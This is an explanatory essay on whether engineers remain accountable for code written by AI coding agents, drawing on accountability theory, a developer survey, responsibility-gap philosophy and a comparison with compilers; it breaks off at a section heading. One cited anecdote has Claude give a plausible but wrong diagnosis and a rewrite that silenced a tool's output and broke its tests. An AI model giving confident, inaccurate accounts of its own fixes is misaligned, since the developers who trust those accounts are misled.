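# Automation and ownership: whether people remain accountable for engineering work they delegate to AI

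## Delegated engineering work and the claim that people still own it

In software engineering, an AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a file editor and a command line, that plans and carries out a task over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them and tests the result. Such agents became common in software companies during 2025 and 2026. Most people who use them hold that a human remains accountable for the code even when an agent writes it.

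People often say that those who delegate engineering work to AI agents still own the outcome. Owning an outcome here means accepting that one must answer for it, whoever or whatever did the work. Whether people who delegate still own outcomes in more than name depends on what they do between requesting the work and releasing it, and on what answering for it involves.

### One change, from request to release

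Customers of an online shop might want to correct a delivery address after ordering. Someone at the shop writes down the task, either in a sentence or two or as a full specification of what the program must do. A person nearly always does this step, although a company can also let an incoming error report start an agent automatically.

The agent reads the shop's code and proposes a plan, which the person may correct or simply approve. Then the agent works in a loop. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on how agents change the profession, describes the agent taking in an observation, such as an error message, choosing an action, carrying it out and taking in the result. In the paper's diagram, a person must approve every consequential or irreversible action, and a blocked action goes back for revision. In practice, programmers can set the agent to ask before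 it runs a command, or they can turn those requests off.

Alenezi uses simple arithmetic to show why checkpoints matter. If a task takes *n* steps that depend on one another, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is about 36%. Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound, which looks wrong, since an agent that runs tests and repairs its own mistakes can beat it. The formula is still a good reason not to judge a long task by how good each step looks.

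When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the program. Tests and other automated checks run on the change, and a second agent may review it. In many companies, a person must then approve the change before it can be merged into the program. This arrangement, in which the machine's work takes effect only after a person acts, is called having a human in the loop. After the merge, deployment releases the new version to customers. If deployment is automated, the approval is the last human step before release. People can still watch for faults afterwards and withdraw the change.

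A person can step in at almost any point in delegated engineering work, but often has to act only twice, to request the work and to approve the result. The approval is required only by the company's own rules. It is technically possible for a programmer to let an agent put its changes straight into the program.

Suppose the agent's change updates the address in the customer's account but not on labels the warehouse has already printed. Every test passes because nobody wrote one for printed labels. A person sees the passing tests and a clear description and approves the pull request, and parcels go to the old addresses. Engineers would call this a silent defect, meaning one that automated checks do not reveal.

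### How much code this concerns

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report on how much the company's AI systems contribute to their own development. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Decoder gave Claude's share as "over 90" percent in its headline but as more than 80 percent, for code entering the production codebase, in its text.

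Anthropic sells the tool and is not a typical software company. A wider measure gives a much smaller number. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code at 4.5% of all public commits (recorded sets of edits) on GitHub, the code-hosting site, or 2.6 million a week. That figure leaves out rival agents and all private company code. There is little doubt that the use of coding agents is growing. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

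These figures don't measure how closely anyone looked at the code, but The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The pressure to go faster therefore falls on the approval, the step that is supposed to keep a person accountable.

### What accountability is

The definition of accountability that writers on AI most often borrow comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union officials were accountable at all, but found the word too vague to use because it had become a general term of praise for good government. He narrowed it to a social relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a professional body or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions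 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens includes consequences because without them, being held to account would be no different from merely supplying information. They need only be possible, so a forum that ends up praising the actor has still held the actor to account. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers informal ones, such as a ruined reputation, and forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right.

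This definition excludes transparency and control, which people readily confuse with accountability. Transparency is different because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer a particular forum's questions about it. A complete public log of everything the agent did to the shop's code would help a forum but could not replace one. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and rules set in advance, whereas accountability looks back at conduct.

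Later writers have applied the definition to AI with small changes. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges, and treats the accountability relation as present only if it has all five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications. A company that writes "the approving engineer is accountable" into its handbook has named an actor, but it has not yet said who will question the engineer or by what standard.

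With the misdirected parcels in view, accountability comes apart from several neighbouring ideas:

- **Authorship** is a matter of who or what wrote the code. The agent did.
- **Causation** is a matter of what brought the harm about. Here the causes include the agent's code, the vague request, the missing test and the approval.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. The shop may owe its customers refunds even if nobody there did anything careless or understood the fault.
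- **Property** is a matter of who holds rights in the code. The shop may hold them all, and that leaves open who has to explain the lost parcels.

An accountable person can be made to justify what happened to a manager, customers or a court. That requires answerability, the ability to explain and justify the decision. An engineer who is the named approver may lack this ability and be able to say only that the tests passed.

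Several people contributed to this change, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and he describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach morally the most adequate, and it is typical of the professions. It also needs the most information about who did what, and that information is less useful when an agent did most of the work, because no person made the largest contribution.

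### What programmers mean by ownership

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) began with the 2025 writings of four experienced engineers who had adopted agents early. They chose these engineers for their established reputations and their candour about failures. The researchers read all four as keeping responsibility for the outcome, though the engineers' accounts of how they do so differ a good deal.

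Armin Ronacher, who was building production infrastructure, reviews every line of code, treats it as if he had written it himself, and remains responsible for how the system runs. Simon Willison says developers have a duty to deliver code they have proven to work, first by trying it by hand and then by adding an automated test that would fail without the change. He calls it a "dereliction of duty" to hand colleagues large untested pull requests and leave the checking to them. Mitchell Hashimoto, who documented every agent session behind one feature of his terminal program Ghostty, emphasizes a final manual review before release. If an agent fixes a bug and he does not understand the fix, he removes it.

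Peter Steinberger runs between three and eight agents in parallel and has given up pull requests because working without them is faster. He reads little of the resulting code, but he knows which components exist and how they fit together, thinks hard about the architecture, and steps in when something looks wrong. Ververs and colleagues interpret this as ownership at the level of the whole system, but the passages they quote from him are about design and trust in the model, not about answering for failures. Their summary that accountability is unchanged under delegation "across all four cases" is therefore better supported for the other three.

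These accounts would lead to different answers in the case of the parcels. Ronacher should be able to explain the faulty line. Willison could show what he had tested, though that might not have included printed labels. Steinberger could explain how the ordering and warehouse systems connect, but perhaps not why this change missed one of them. All three would say that they owned the outcome.

The researchers then ran a survey from 4 August to 15 September 2026. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, they removed 132 who had skipped too many of the central items, 33 who had given the same answer to every one of those items, and 6 who had failed an attention check. Of the remaining 242, 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Nearly all respondents agreed that developers should answer for defects in their agent's code exactly as they would for defects in their own. Among the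 162 agent users who responded, 90% agreed and 2% disagreed. Among 67 non-users, 94% agreed.

Most users (86%) also agreed with a companion statement that a defect in agent-written code can result from an error by the AI tool, the human, or both. Most users thus accept that the tool may be at fault but would still hold the developer accountable.

The survey also asked who *should* do each part of the work. The agent users' answers, in percent, ran as follows for the steps that matter most here:

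| Activity | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent mainly or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Splitting work into chunks a human can review | 27 | 30 | 43 |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36 | 28 | 36 |
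| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |

In the last two rows, users overwhelmingly reserve the final decision for a person but are evenly split on who should do the examination behind it. A person can make a sound decision based on someone else's examination, as managers routinely do, but can also end up approving the work without really deciding. A respondent who complained of having to judge code written by "another identity" described ending up where "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

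The 90% figure comes from a survey whose researchers recruited through their own networks and 21 LinkedIn groups, so there is no defined population or response rate, and they claim no representativeness. Of the 196 respondents who named a country, 63% worked in Germany. German and other respondents answered the accountability question almost identically (averages of 4.53 and 4.47 on a five-point scale), which makes a national bias unlikely, but the sample was still limited to people willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about agents. With agreement this lopsided, the wording of the statement is probably a bigger problem than the sampling. The statement concerns what *should* happen, so agreement with it is not evidence that anyone questions developers or imposes consequences on them. It also doesn't specify who would hold developers to account. And a respondent could agree that developers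 should be "just as accountable as if they had written the code" while believing that programmers rarely answer for anything.

### The argument for undiminished accountability

There is little disagreement, then, about whether a human should be accountable. Ronacher and Steinberger could both tick "strongly agree" and go back to practices that have little in common. The dispute is over what accountability requires of the person who holds it. Behind the common view lies an argument that its supporters seldom spell out in full:

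1. Someone must answer for an engineering outcome, and an AI system cannot.
2. Engineers have long delegated work to tools, to libraries (ready-made code that others maintain) and to other people, and have still answered for the result.
3. An AI agent is, for this purpose, like those.
4. An expert who reviews and approves its work has enough control and knowledge to answer for it.

Therefore delegation leaves human accountability intact.

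Alenezi asserts the first premise and something very near the conclusion, claiming that agents "do not assume responsibility for outcomes" and that engineers, who used to be accountable as authors, are now accountable as owners of the outcome. The paper gives no separate evidence for this. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, offers a reason for the first premise in terms close to Bovens's. In too many cases, people cannot question today's AI systems, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them. An agent will explain its change to the shop's code when asked, but it is hard to say what consequence it could face for a bad explanation. However, Kun is describing present systems and goes on to look for ways to make AI accountable, so his claim is weaker than the premise's unqualified "cannot".

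The second premise is historical and hardly anyone contests it, but the third is easier to dispute. *No One to Blame* (2026), which applies Bovens's definition to agents, describes a shift from predictable tools to systems whose behaviour people may no longer fully control. If so, the long record of engineers answering for their tools may not apply to agents. The fourth premise introduces two conditions: that the responsible person could have changed the outcome, and that they knew, or should have known, what was being done and what it risked. Whoever approved the address change could clearly have refused it, but it is much less clear whether they should have known about the labels.

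The first premise cannot make up for a weak fourth premise. If someone must answer for the work and the AI system cannot, then a human ought to be in a position to do so, but there may be no human who is.

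## What it takes to answer for an outcome

The first premise combines a demand with a factual claim, that an AI system cannot answer for an engineering outcome. Most philosophers who write on the subject accept the factual claim. *Instrumental Robots*, a paper on who is responsible for what machines do, holds, like most, that only moral agents can be morally responsible and that current AI systems are not moral agents. But according to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Christian List has argued that some AI systems may be enough like companies and other groups to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. Unlike a company, though, a coding agent has no money of its own to pay damages.

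A requirement that someone answer for an outcome may go unmet. Suppose an online shop advertises 20% off for everyone over a summer weekend, on top of the 10% that members always get. A member's €100 basket should cost €70. Someone at the shop tells an agent: "Add a 20% summer discount for all customers. Members keep their 10%." An old rule in the shop's code, written for vouchers, applies only the larger of two discounts. The agent follows that rule, so members pay €80. The automated checks cover a non-member during the sale and a member on an ordinary day, and both pass. A reviewer with fifteen minutes to spare reads the change and approves it. Over the weekend, the shop overcharges 5,000 members with €100 baskets by €10 each.

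### Control and knowledge

The fourth premise rests on the two conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. Control means the person could have changed the outcome, and knowledge means they knew, or should have known, what was happening and what the risks were.

A lot depends on what the reviewer should have known. Someone who approved the discount without opening the change would have no excuse for not knowing what it did, because checking it was their job. A reviewer who read every line but had no way to learn what the shop had promised its members has a much better excuse.

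Control also depends on knowledge. The reviewer could have kept the change from reaching customers by rejecting it, but that power is of little use to someone who can't tell which changes to reject. Rejecting every change would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

Naming a person responsible satisfies neither condition. If the shop's handbook makes the reviewer accountable for every approved change, the reviewer still has the same fifteen minutes and the same information. Others know whom to turn to, and the person named has a reason to find out more beforehand, but whether they can do so depends on time, access and authority.

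A person's role can make them responsible for something they control only in small part. A decades-old American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although autopilot software now controls most of a typical flight. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of blame after accidents with automated systems, observes that control has spread among people and machines while responsibility has stayed where it was. Liability is separate from responsibility, though people often confuse the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out.

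### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, although a machine acting for people caused it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines make such gaps unavoidable:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among real alternatives.
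2. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for using it as described. If it behaves otherwise, the manufacturer answers.
3. The behaviour of a learning machine is not fixed in this way. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
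5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

Society must therefore either blame people unjustly or face harms for which its traditional ideas of responsibility supply nobody to blame.

Matthias explains the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. For the third step, he imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Because such a machine learns by trial and error, its mistakes are part of how it works and don't show that anyone built it badly.

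A coding agent fits the third step only in part. Its behaviour is hard to predict, and nobody can tell what it will do next just by inspecting its neural network. But it produces a program, which people can read before it reaches customers. The rule that overcharged the members was only a few lines long. Matthias himself describes readable code as the old, unproblematic situation, in which a programmer can inspect, explain and correct each statement. He does worry that the creator of a machine-written program neither knows its exact code nor can check it for errors, but he was thinking of programs that evolve through random variation and selection, which may well be unreadable. People who don't know what an agent's code does can often find out by reading it.

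Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check the machine's work. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he says that if every machine could have an expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. Software companies are a counterexample, since they employ people who could write the code themselves but still use agents because agents write it faster. Matthias also says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. A weaker form of this applies to software, where checking that took as long as writing would cancel most of the time saved. A responsibility gap in agent-written software would therefore usually arise because nobody had looked closely enough, which companies can partly control.

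He also gives a reason to doubt that someone must answer for every bad outcome. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. This seems right, but people can establish that nobody was at fault only by asking the technician what happened and judging the reply. So perhaps the premise should be only that somebody must be able to explain how the outcome came about, even if nobody deserves blame.

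### Lost and misplaced blame

Sometimes a responsible person exists but is hard to find. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning.

"Many hands" is the same problem Bovens describes. "Bugs" become a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as unavoidable. If a member's order gets the wrong discount, for example, nobody asks why there was no test for that case. People use the computer as a scapegoat when they blame it as if it were a moral actor. Under "ownership without liability", a technology company holds the rights to a product but denies responsibility for what the product does.

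Coding agents probably strengthen the scapegoat barrier most. When computers only ran programs that people had written, blaming the computer was a fairly obvious way to avoid naming the programmer. An agent that interprets an ambiguous instruction does something closer to making a decision, so "the agent got it wrong" is a more believable excuse.

Elish describes the opposite failure, in which blame reaches a person, but the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and the technology appears faultless.

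One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the auxiliary pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

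Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that, without human failures, this would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this story leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The operators controlled the pumps but didn't know enough to use them well. A reviewer who can see a change but not the promise it is supposed to implement is in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

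Elish picked her accidents to illustrate the idea, and much of her evidence is press coverage, so she cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error led to six known accidents with massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians, who could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already determined where the fault lay. Nissenbaum still used them as her example of many hands, because blaming the manufacturer did not settle which of its programmers and executives should answer for the overdoses. But slow inquiries seem to treat operators more fairly than quick ones, so a software company has reason not to begin by looking up who approved the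 change.

### Ways of answering for the agent

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility tracing. One could reply to Matthias by tracing the harm back to the choice to delegate.

Matthias comes close to considering this reply. He allows that a lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate point. He also denies that statistics help, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance, that doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This seems mistaken. The drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, so he would also escape responsibility if it required foreseeing the particular harm. Knowing the kind of harm and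 roughly how likely it is should be enough, and people who regularly use coding agents learn that agents sometimes misread vague instructions.

Tracing changes what the person answers for. Someone at the shop can explain why it let an agent change prices and why one approval seemed enough, but perhaps not why the agent applied a rule for vouchers. Who made the earlier choice also matters. An employee whose manager says to use the agent and finish by Friday has chosen less freely than the driver did, so much of the responsibility traces back to the manager.

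People can also take on responsibility in advance, as Ronacher does when he treats every line of an agent's code as his own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result, but they know both possible outcomes before they toss it. Matthias's operator likewise accepts responsibility by switching on a machine whose manual describes what it will do. Ronacher reads the code, so he too knows what he is accepting, unlike someone who takes responsibility for code without reading it.

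Whether such a promise is enough depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Danaher reports that a European Commission document distinguishes five gaps. There may be nobody to give a public account of a harm, nobody to blame for it, nobody to pay compensation, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who cultivates a disposition to take responsibility. A promise made in advance can supply someone to pay compensation and someone with a duty to prevent the harm. It does not by itself enable anyone to explain what happened, and it would still be unfair to blame a person who could not have prevented the harm. The duty may be the most valuable part, because a programmer who knows in March that they will answer for July's prices has time to add a test for members.

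In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) denies that there is any special gap to close. In Danaher's summary, the argument has two parts. If the machine is not a fitting target for blame and responsibility traces to no human, the demand that someone be held responsible is ill-founded. If responsibility does trace to a human, that human can be held responsible. This may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but it doesn't help anyone who holds that someone must answer, because in the first case Tigard removes the gap by rejecting the demand.

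Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the control and knowledge conditions a "red herring" because evidence from cognitive science shows that individual humans have very similar trouble meeting them. This is a fair warning against comparing agents with an imaginary programmer who understands every line and remembers why it is there. But they grant that AI can make these problems worse, and how much worse matters when judging whether a particular reviewer could have caught a particular error. Kiener (2025) also thinks "gap" is the wrong word, but because he sees an abundance of responsibility, with numerous people responsible for the same harm. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace these disagreements to older disputes about what responsibility is, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. More facts about AI are therefore unlikely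 to settle these disagreements.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they help with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and any decision leaves a moral stain. An example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People cope by telling themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by deciding and living with the psychological consequences, or by passing the decision to somebody else. Passing it to a machine may do less harm, because no other person has to carry the burden, but only if society does not insist on finding someone to hold responsible. He claims this only for some cases, and ordinary software defects are rarely among them. The shop faced no conflict of obligations when it promised members a price of €70 and charged them €80.

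Low stakes are a better reason to tolerate an accountability gap in software. The shop could refund everyone on Monday morning and decide it isn't worth finding out who should have noticed. But someone would have to make that decision and could be asked to defend it.

### Meaningful human control

Ideally, people would know before any harm occurs whether someone will be able to answer for it. States and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory that would also apply to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

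Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough, and they set two conditions instead, tracking and tracing. A person in the loop may influence some parts of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may lack the information or options to do anything sensible. They quote two other writers' description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A reviewer who approves code whenever the tests pass is close to doing the same.

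Tracking requires a system, which includes both the machine and the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One example of a failure to track is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got every new picture right, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

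The shop's discount fails this test. If the shop had promised members only the larger of the two discounts, the same instruction would have fit that promise, and the agent would have found the same old rule and written the same code. The code would have been correct, but only by luck, because the result did not depend on what the shop had promised. The results of the automated checks did not depend on it either, since they would have passed under either promise.

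Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of tracing is stricter than the one in the drunk driver case. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody means to misuse the weapon, but no one person both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

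On this account, people can have meaningful human control without being close to the event. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under such control if it has its own lane. Similarly, a shop could let agents change page layouts freely but not prices. Even without an approval step, this might give the shop more control than requiring approval from reviewers who have no time to check the changes properly.

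The account leaves a good deal to judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that how well a system must respond to human reasons depends on the setting. "In a position to understand" can also be read broadly or narrowly. Any competent programmer could understand the discount rule given a week, so the phrase excludes very little unless it accounts for the time and information the person actually had.

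### Who could answer for the discount

Some other facts about the shop help decide who could answer for the mistake. The manager had moved the start of the sale from Monday to the preceding Friday and cancelled the usual trial orders to save time. The reviewer had not seen the advertisement. The tool's maker had designed the agent to make a reasonable guess instead of stopping to ask when an instruction was unclear. Under the shop's handbook, whoever approves a change is accountable for it.

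| | Control | Knowledge | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who gave the task | Could have stated the €70 price or asked for a test of it | Knew the promise, but perhaps not the voucher rule | Requested the work |
| Reviewer | Could have rejected the change or asked a question | Could see the rule, but not the promise | Named as accountable |
| Manager | Set the deadline and cancelled the trial orders | Knew that a check was missing, but not what was in the code | In charge of the team, but not named |
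| Tool's maker | Could have made the agent ask | Knew that the agent guesses, but nothing about this shop | Outside supplier |

The person who gave the task comes closest to meeting both conditions. They knew what members should pay, and a worked example of the price in the instruction would probably have prevented the error. How much they should have foreseen depends on whether they knew about the voucher rule. If they didn't, they were a little careless in their wording but hardly negligent.

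Whether the reviewer should have known depends on how the agent described its change. If the description included the assumption that discounts do not combine, the reviewer had a reason to question it. If it mentioned only that members kept their 10%, the reviewer could have found the error only by knowing about an advertisement from another department. Under the handbook, the reviewer is equally accountable in both cases.

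The manager did not know what was in the code but controlled whether anyone would find the mistake in time. One trial order by a member would have shown a price of €80. Cancelling the trial orders is the decision that most needs explaining, and the pull request does not show it.

The tool's maker decided how the agent would handle unclear instructions for all its customers. It can answer for that choice and for how clearly it warned them that the agent might guess, but it cannot explain why this shop's members paid the wrong price, because it could not have known what the shop had promised them.

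Several people share responsibility here, so this is closer to Kiener's abundance and there is no responsibility gap. But the handbook assigns all the responsibility to the reviewer, who may have had no good way of spotting the error. If the shop only disciplines the reviewer, it makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone. It can get a proper explanation by also questioning the manager and the person who gave the task.

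If nobody had assigned the task, it would be harder to find anyone who could answer for the outcome. Suppose the shop's marketing system had started the agent automatically when the advertisement went out. The person who wrote the advertisement would know what members should pay but might not know that an agent was changing prices because of it. The programmers who connected the two systems would know about the agent but not what the advertisement had promised. Unless one of them should have found out what the other knew, the shop would have the kind of gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

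## The comparison with compilers

The third premise of the argument for undiminished accountability treats an AI agent as one more thing engineers delegate work to. Of all the tools programmers use, the compiler supports this premise best. Compilers write nearly all the instructions that computers carry out, and hardly any programmer reads those instructions, but programmers are still accountable for their programs.

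### What a compiler does

A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Early programmers wrote these instructions themselves, as numbers or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. A compiler is a program that translates a more readable language, such as Fortran or C, into machine instructions. The programmer writes `total = price + delivery`, and the compiler chooses which instructions do the addition and where the processor holds the numbers.

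Some programmers resisted giving up these choices. Haldar writes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that John Backus's team at IBM developed Fortran in the 1950s, and that it could reduce a program from 1,000 assembly instructions to about 50 statements. Many programmers objected that compiled code would be slower than their own and that they could not trust code they had not written. They were partly right about speed. As late as 1965, Honeywell acknowledged in a briefing for managers that a highly skilled assembly programmer could beat the output of a COBOL compiler, but questioned how many such programmers the average installation had. Even so, Fortran spread quickly. In a 1958 survey that Haldar cites, its compiler had generated over half of all the code running on IBM computers.

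Programmers took longer to stop looking at the output. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs and that every vendor's compiler had its own quirks, so assembly remained the "court of last resort" for finding out why a program didn't work. Language standards changed this by defining what a program means on any machine. Now, when a C program misbehaves, it is much more likely that the programmer misunderstood the language than that the compiler has a bug. Programmers could stop reading machine code because the source code had come to describe reliably what the machine would do.

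### The analogy at its strongest

In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar proposes that a language model is a compiler from English to a programming language. Programmers never have to debug the assembly that a modern compiler generates unless they write compilers, and he expects language models to become as reliable eventually. Das (2025) found that his first objections to AI coding applied almost point by point to early compilers, which also produced bad code and then improved. Dash (2026) observes that most working programmers treat the compiler's output as a black box and leave what lies below it to the toolmakers. With AI tools, programmers may now be treating the code itself the same way.

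These writers are mainly interested in skill and productivity, but their comparison also has a consequence for accountability. Programmers remain accountable for a program even if they never read its machine code. If payroll software underpays people, its programmer can't excuse the error by saying that the compiler wrote the instructions. So if an agent is a compiler for English, people can answer on the same terms for code the agent writes, even if they never read it, and programmers will stop reading every line, as Ronacher still does, much as they stopped checking assembly.

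The analogy doesn't require that a model could replace real compilers. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (Pike, 2025) argues that this is not feasible, but an agent that writes C can leave the rest of the translation to an ordinary compiler. The history doesn't prove much by itself. Programmers once resisted a tool that turned out well, which is a reason to distrust mere unease about agents, but an objection that was wrong about Fortran could still be right about a language model.

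### Determinism

The usual objection is that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and language models are not. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives this as its main reason for rejecting the analogy.

Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, also rejects the analogy but thinks determinism is irrelevant. He imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's storage slots will hold each value. Compiling a program twice would almost certainly produce different instructions, but both versions would do what the programmer wrote, and the compiler would be as useful as before. Making a language model deterministic is also easy. Models normally pick each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Vando set it to zero for a small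 model, which then returned the same one-sentence story each time, though he concedes that the setting does not guarantee this. An agent built on a deterministic model would still make all the usual mistakes, and in the members' discount example it would apply the old voucher rule every time.

Vando seems right that repeatability has little to do with whether someone can trust the output, but it does matter for repairs. Loukides points out that a temperature of zero helps only while the prompt and the model stay the same. A programmer who rewords the request to fix one fault may get a different program with different faults.

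In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar answers the objection in another way. Engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts, and he lists several that programmers already manage, including memory caches and libraries that change without warning. He recommends handling models similarly, with clear specifications, tests, and feedback that can include a person validating the result. This is sensible advice, but it considerably weakens the comparison with compilers. Apart from the specifications, his remedies are ways of checking the output. Programmers don't write tests to check that the compiler turned a plus sign into addition. If agents need this checking, they differ from compilers in the respect that was supposed to excuse people from reading the code.

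### Preserving the meaning of a program

A better objection comes from *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025. Its central claim is that a compiler's one job is to change a program's form while preserving its meaning. If the meaning changes by accident, the compiler has a bug, but a language model comes with no guarantee that it will preserve meaning.

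The article illustrates this with a test in which three leading models of the time were asked to translate a tiny C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python. All three produced a Python function that also adds one, and none mentioned a subtle difference. Whole numbers in C have a maximum size, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when a sum exceeds it, whereas in Python the number just gets bigger.

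The example is weaker than it looks. "Undefined" means that the C standard permits any result, including a bigger number. The Python version gives the same result as the C function for every input where the C result is defined. The translation may have lost behaviour that the programmer relied on even though C doesn't guarantee it, but real compilers lose that too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) mentions a case from Google's Native Client in which a routine tidying of the code introduced an operation that C leaves undefined, and the compiler therefore turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing. Trail of Bits describes compilers as preserving the programmer's intent, but they preserve the meaning that the language's rules give to the text, which can surprise programmers who know the rules badly.

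A better example in the same article involves Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that finds copied source code. When it crashed, a user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, which is one that calls itself, and rewrote it to use a loop. Optimizing compilers routinely do this kind of rewriting, but they have to preserve the program's result. Claude's version stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output and its tests failed. The crash had happened because the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in the case of one letter, and a Mac treats such names as the same by default. Vendetect's developer at first found Claude's explanation plausible because he had written the function months earlier.

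One anecdote can't show how often agents do this, and newer models may do it less, but it does show why nobody could rely on the rewrite without checking it. Still, the analogy works best on tasks like this, because people can compare the new program with an existing one. Keles notes in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers* that models do very well at moving software between languages or systems when people have specified its behaviour well and have thorough tests for it.

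### One request, two programs

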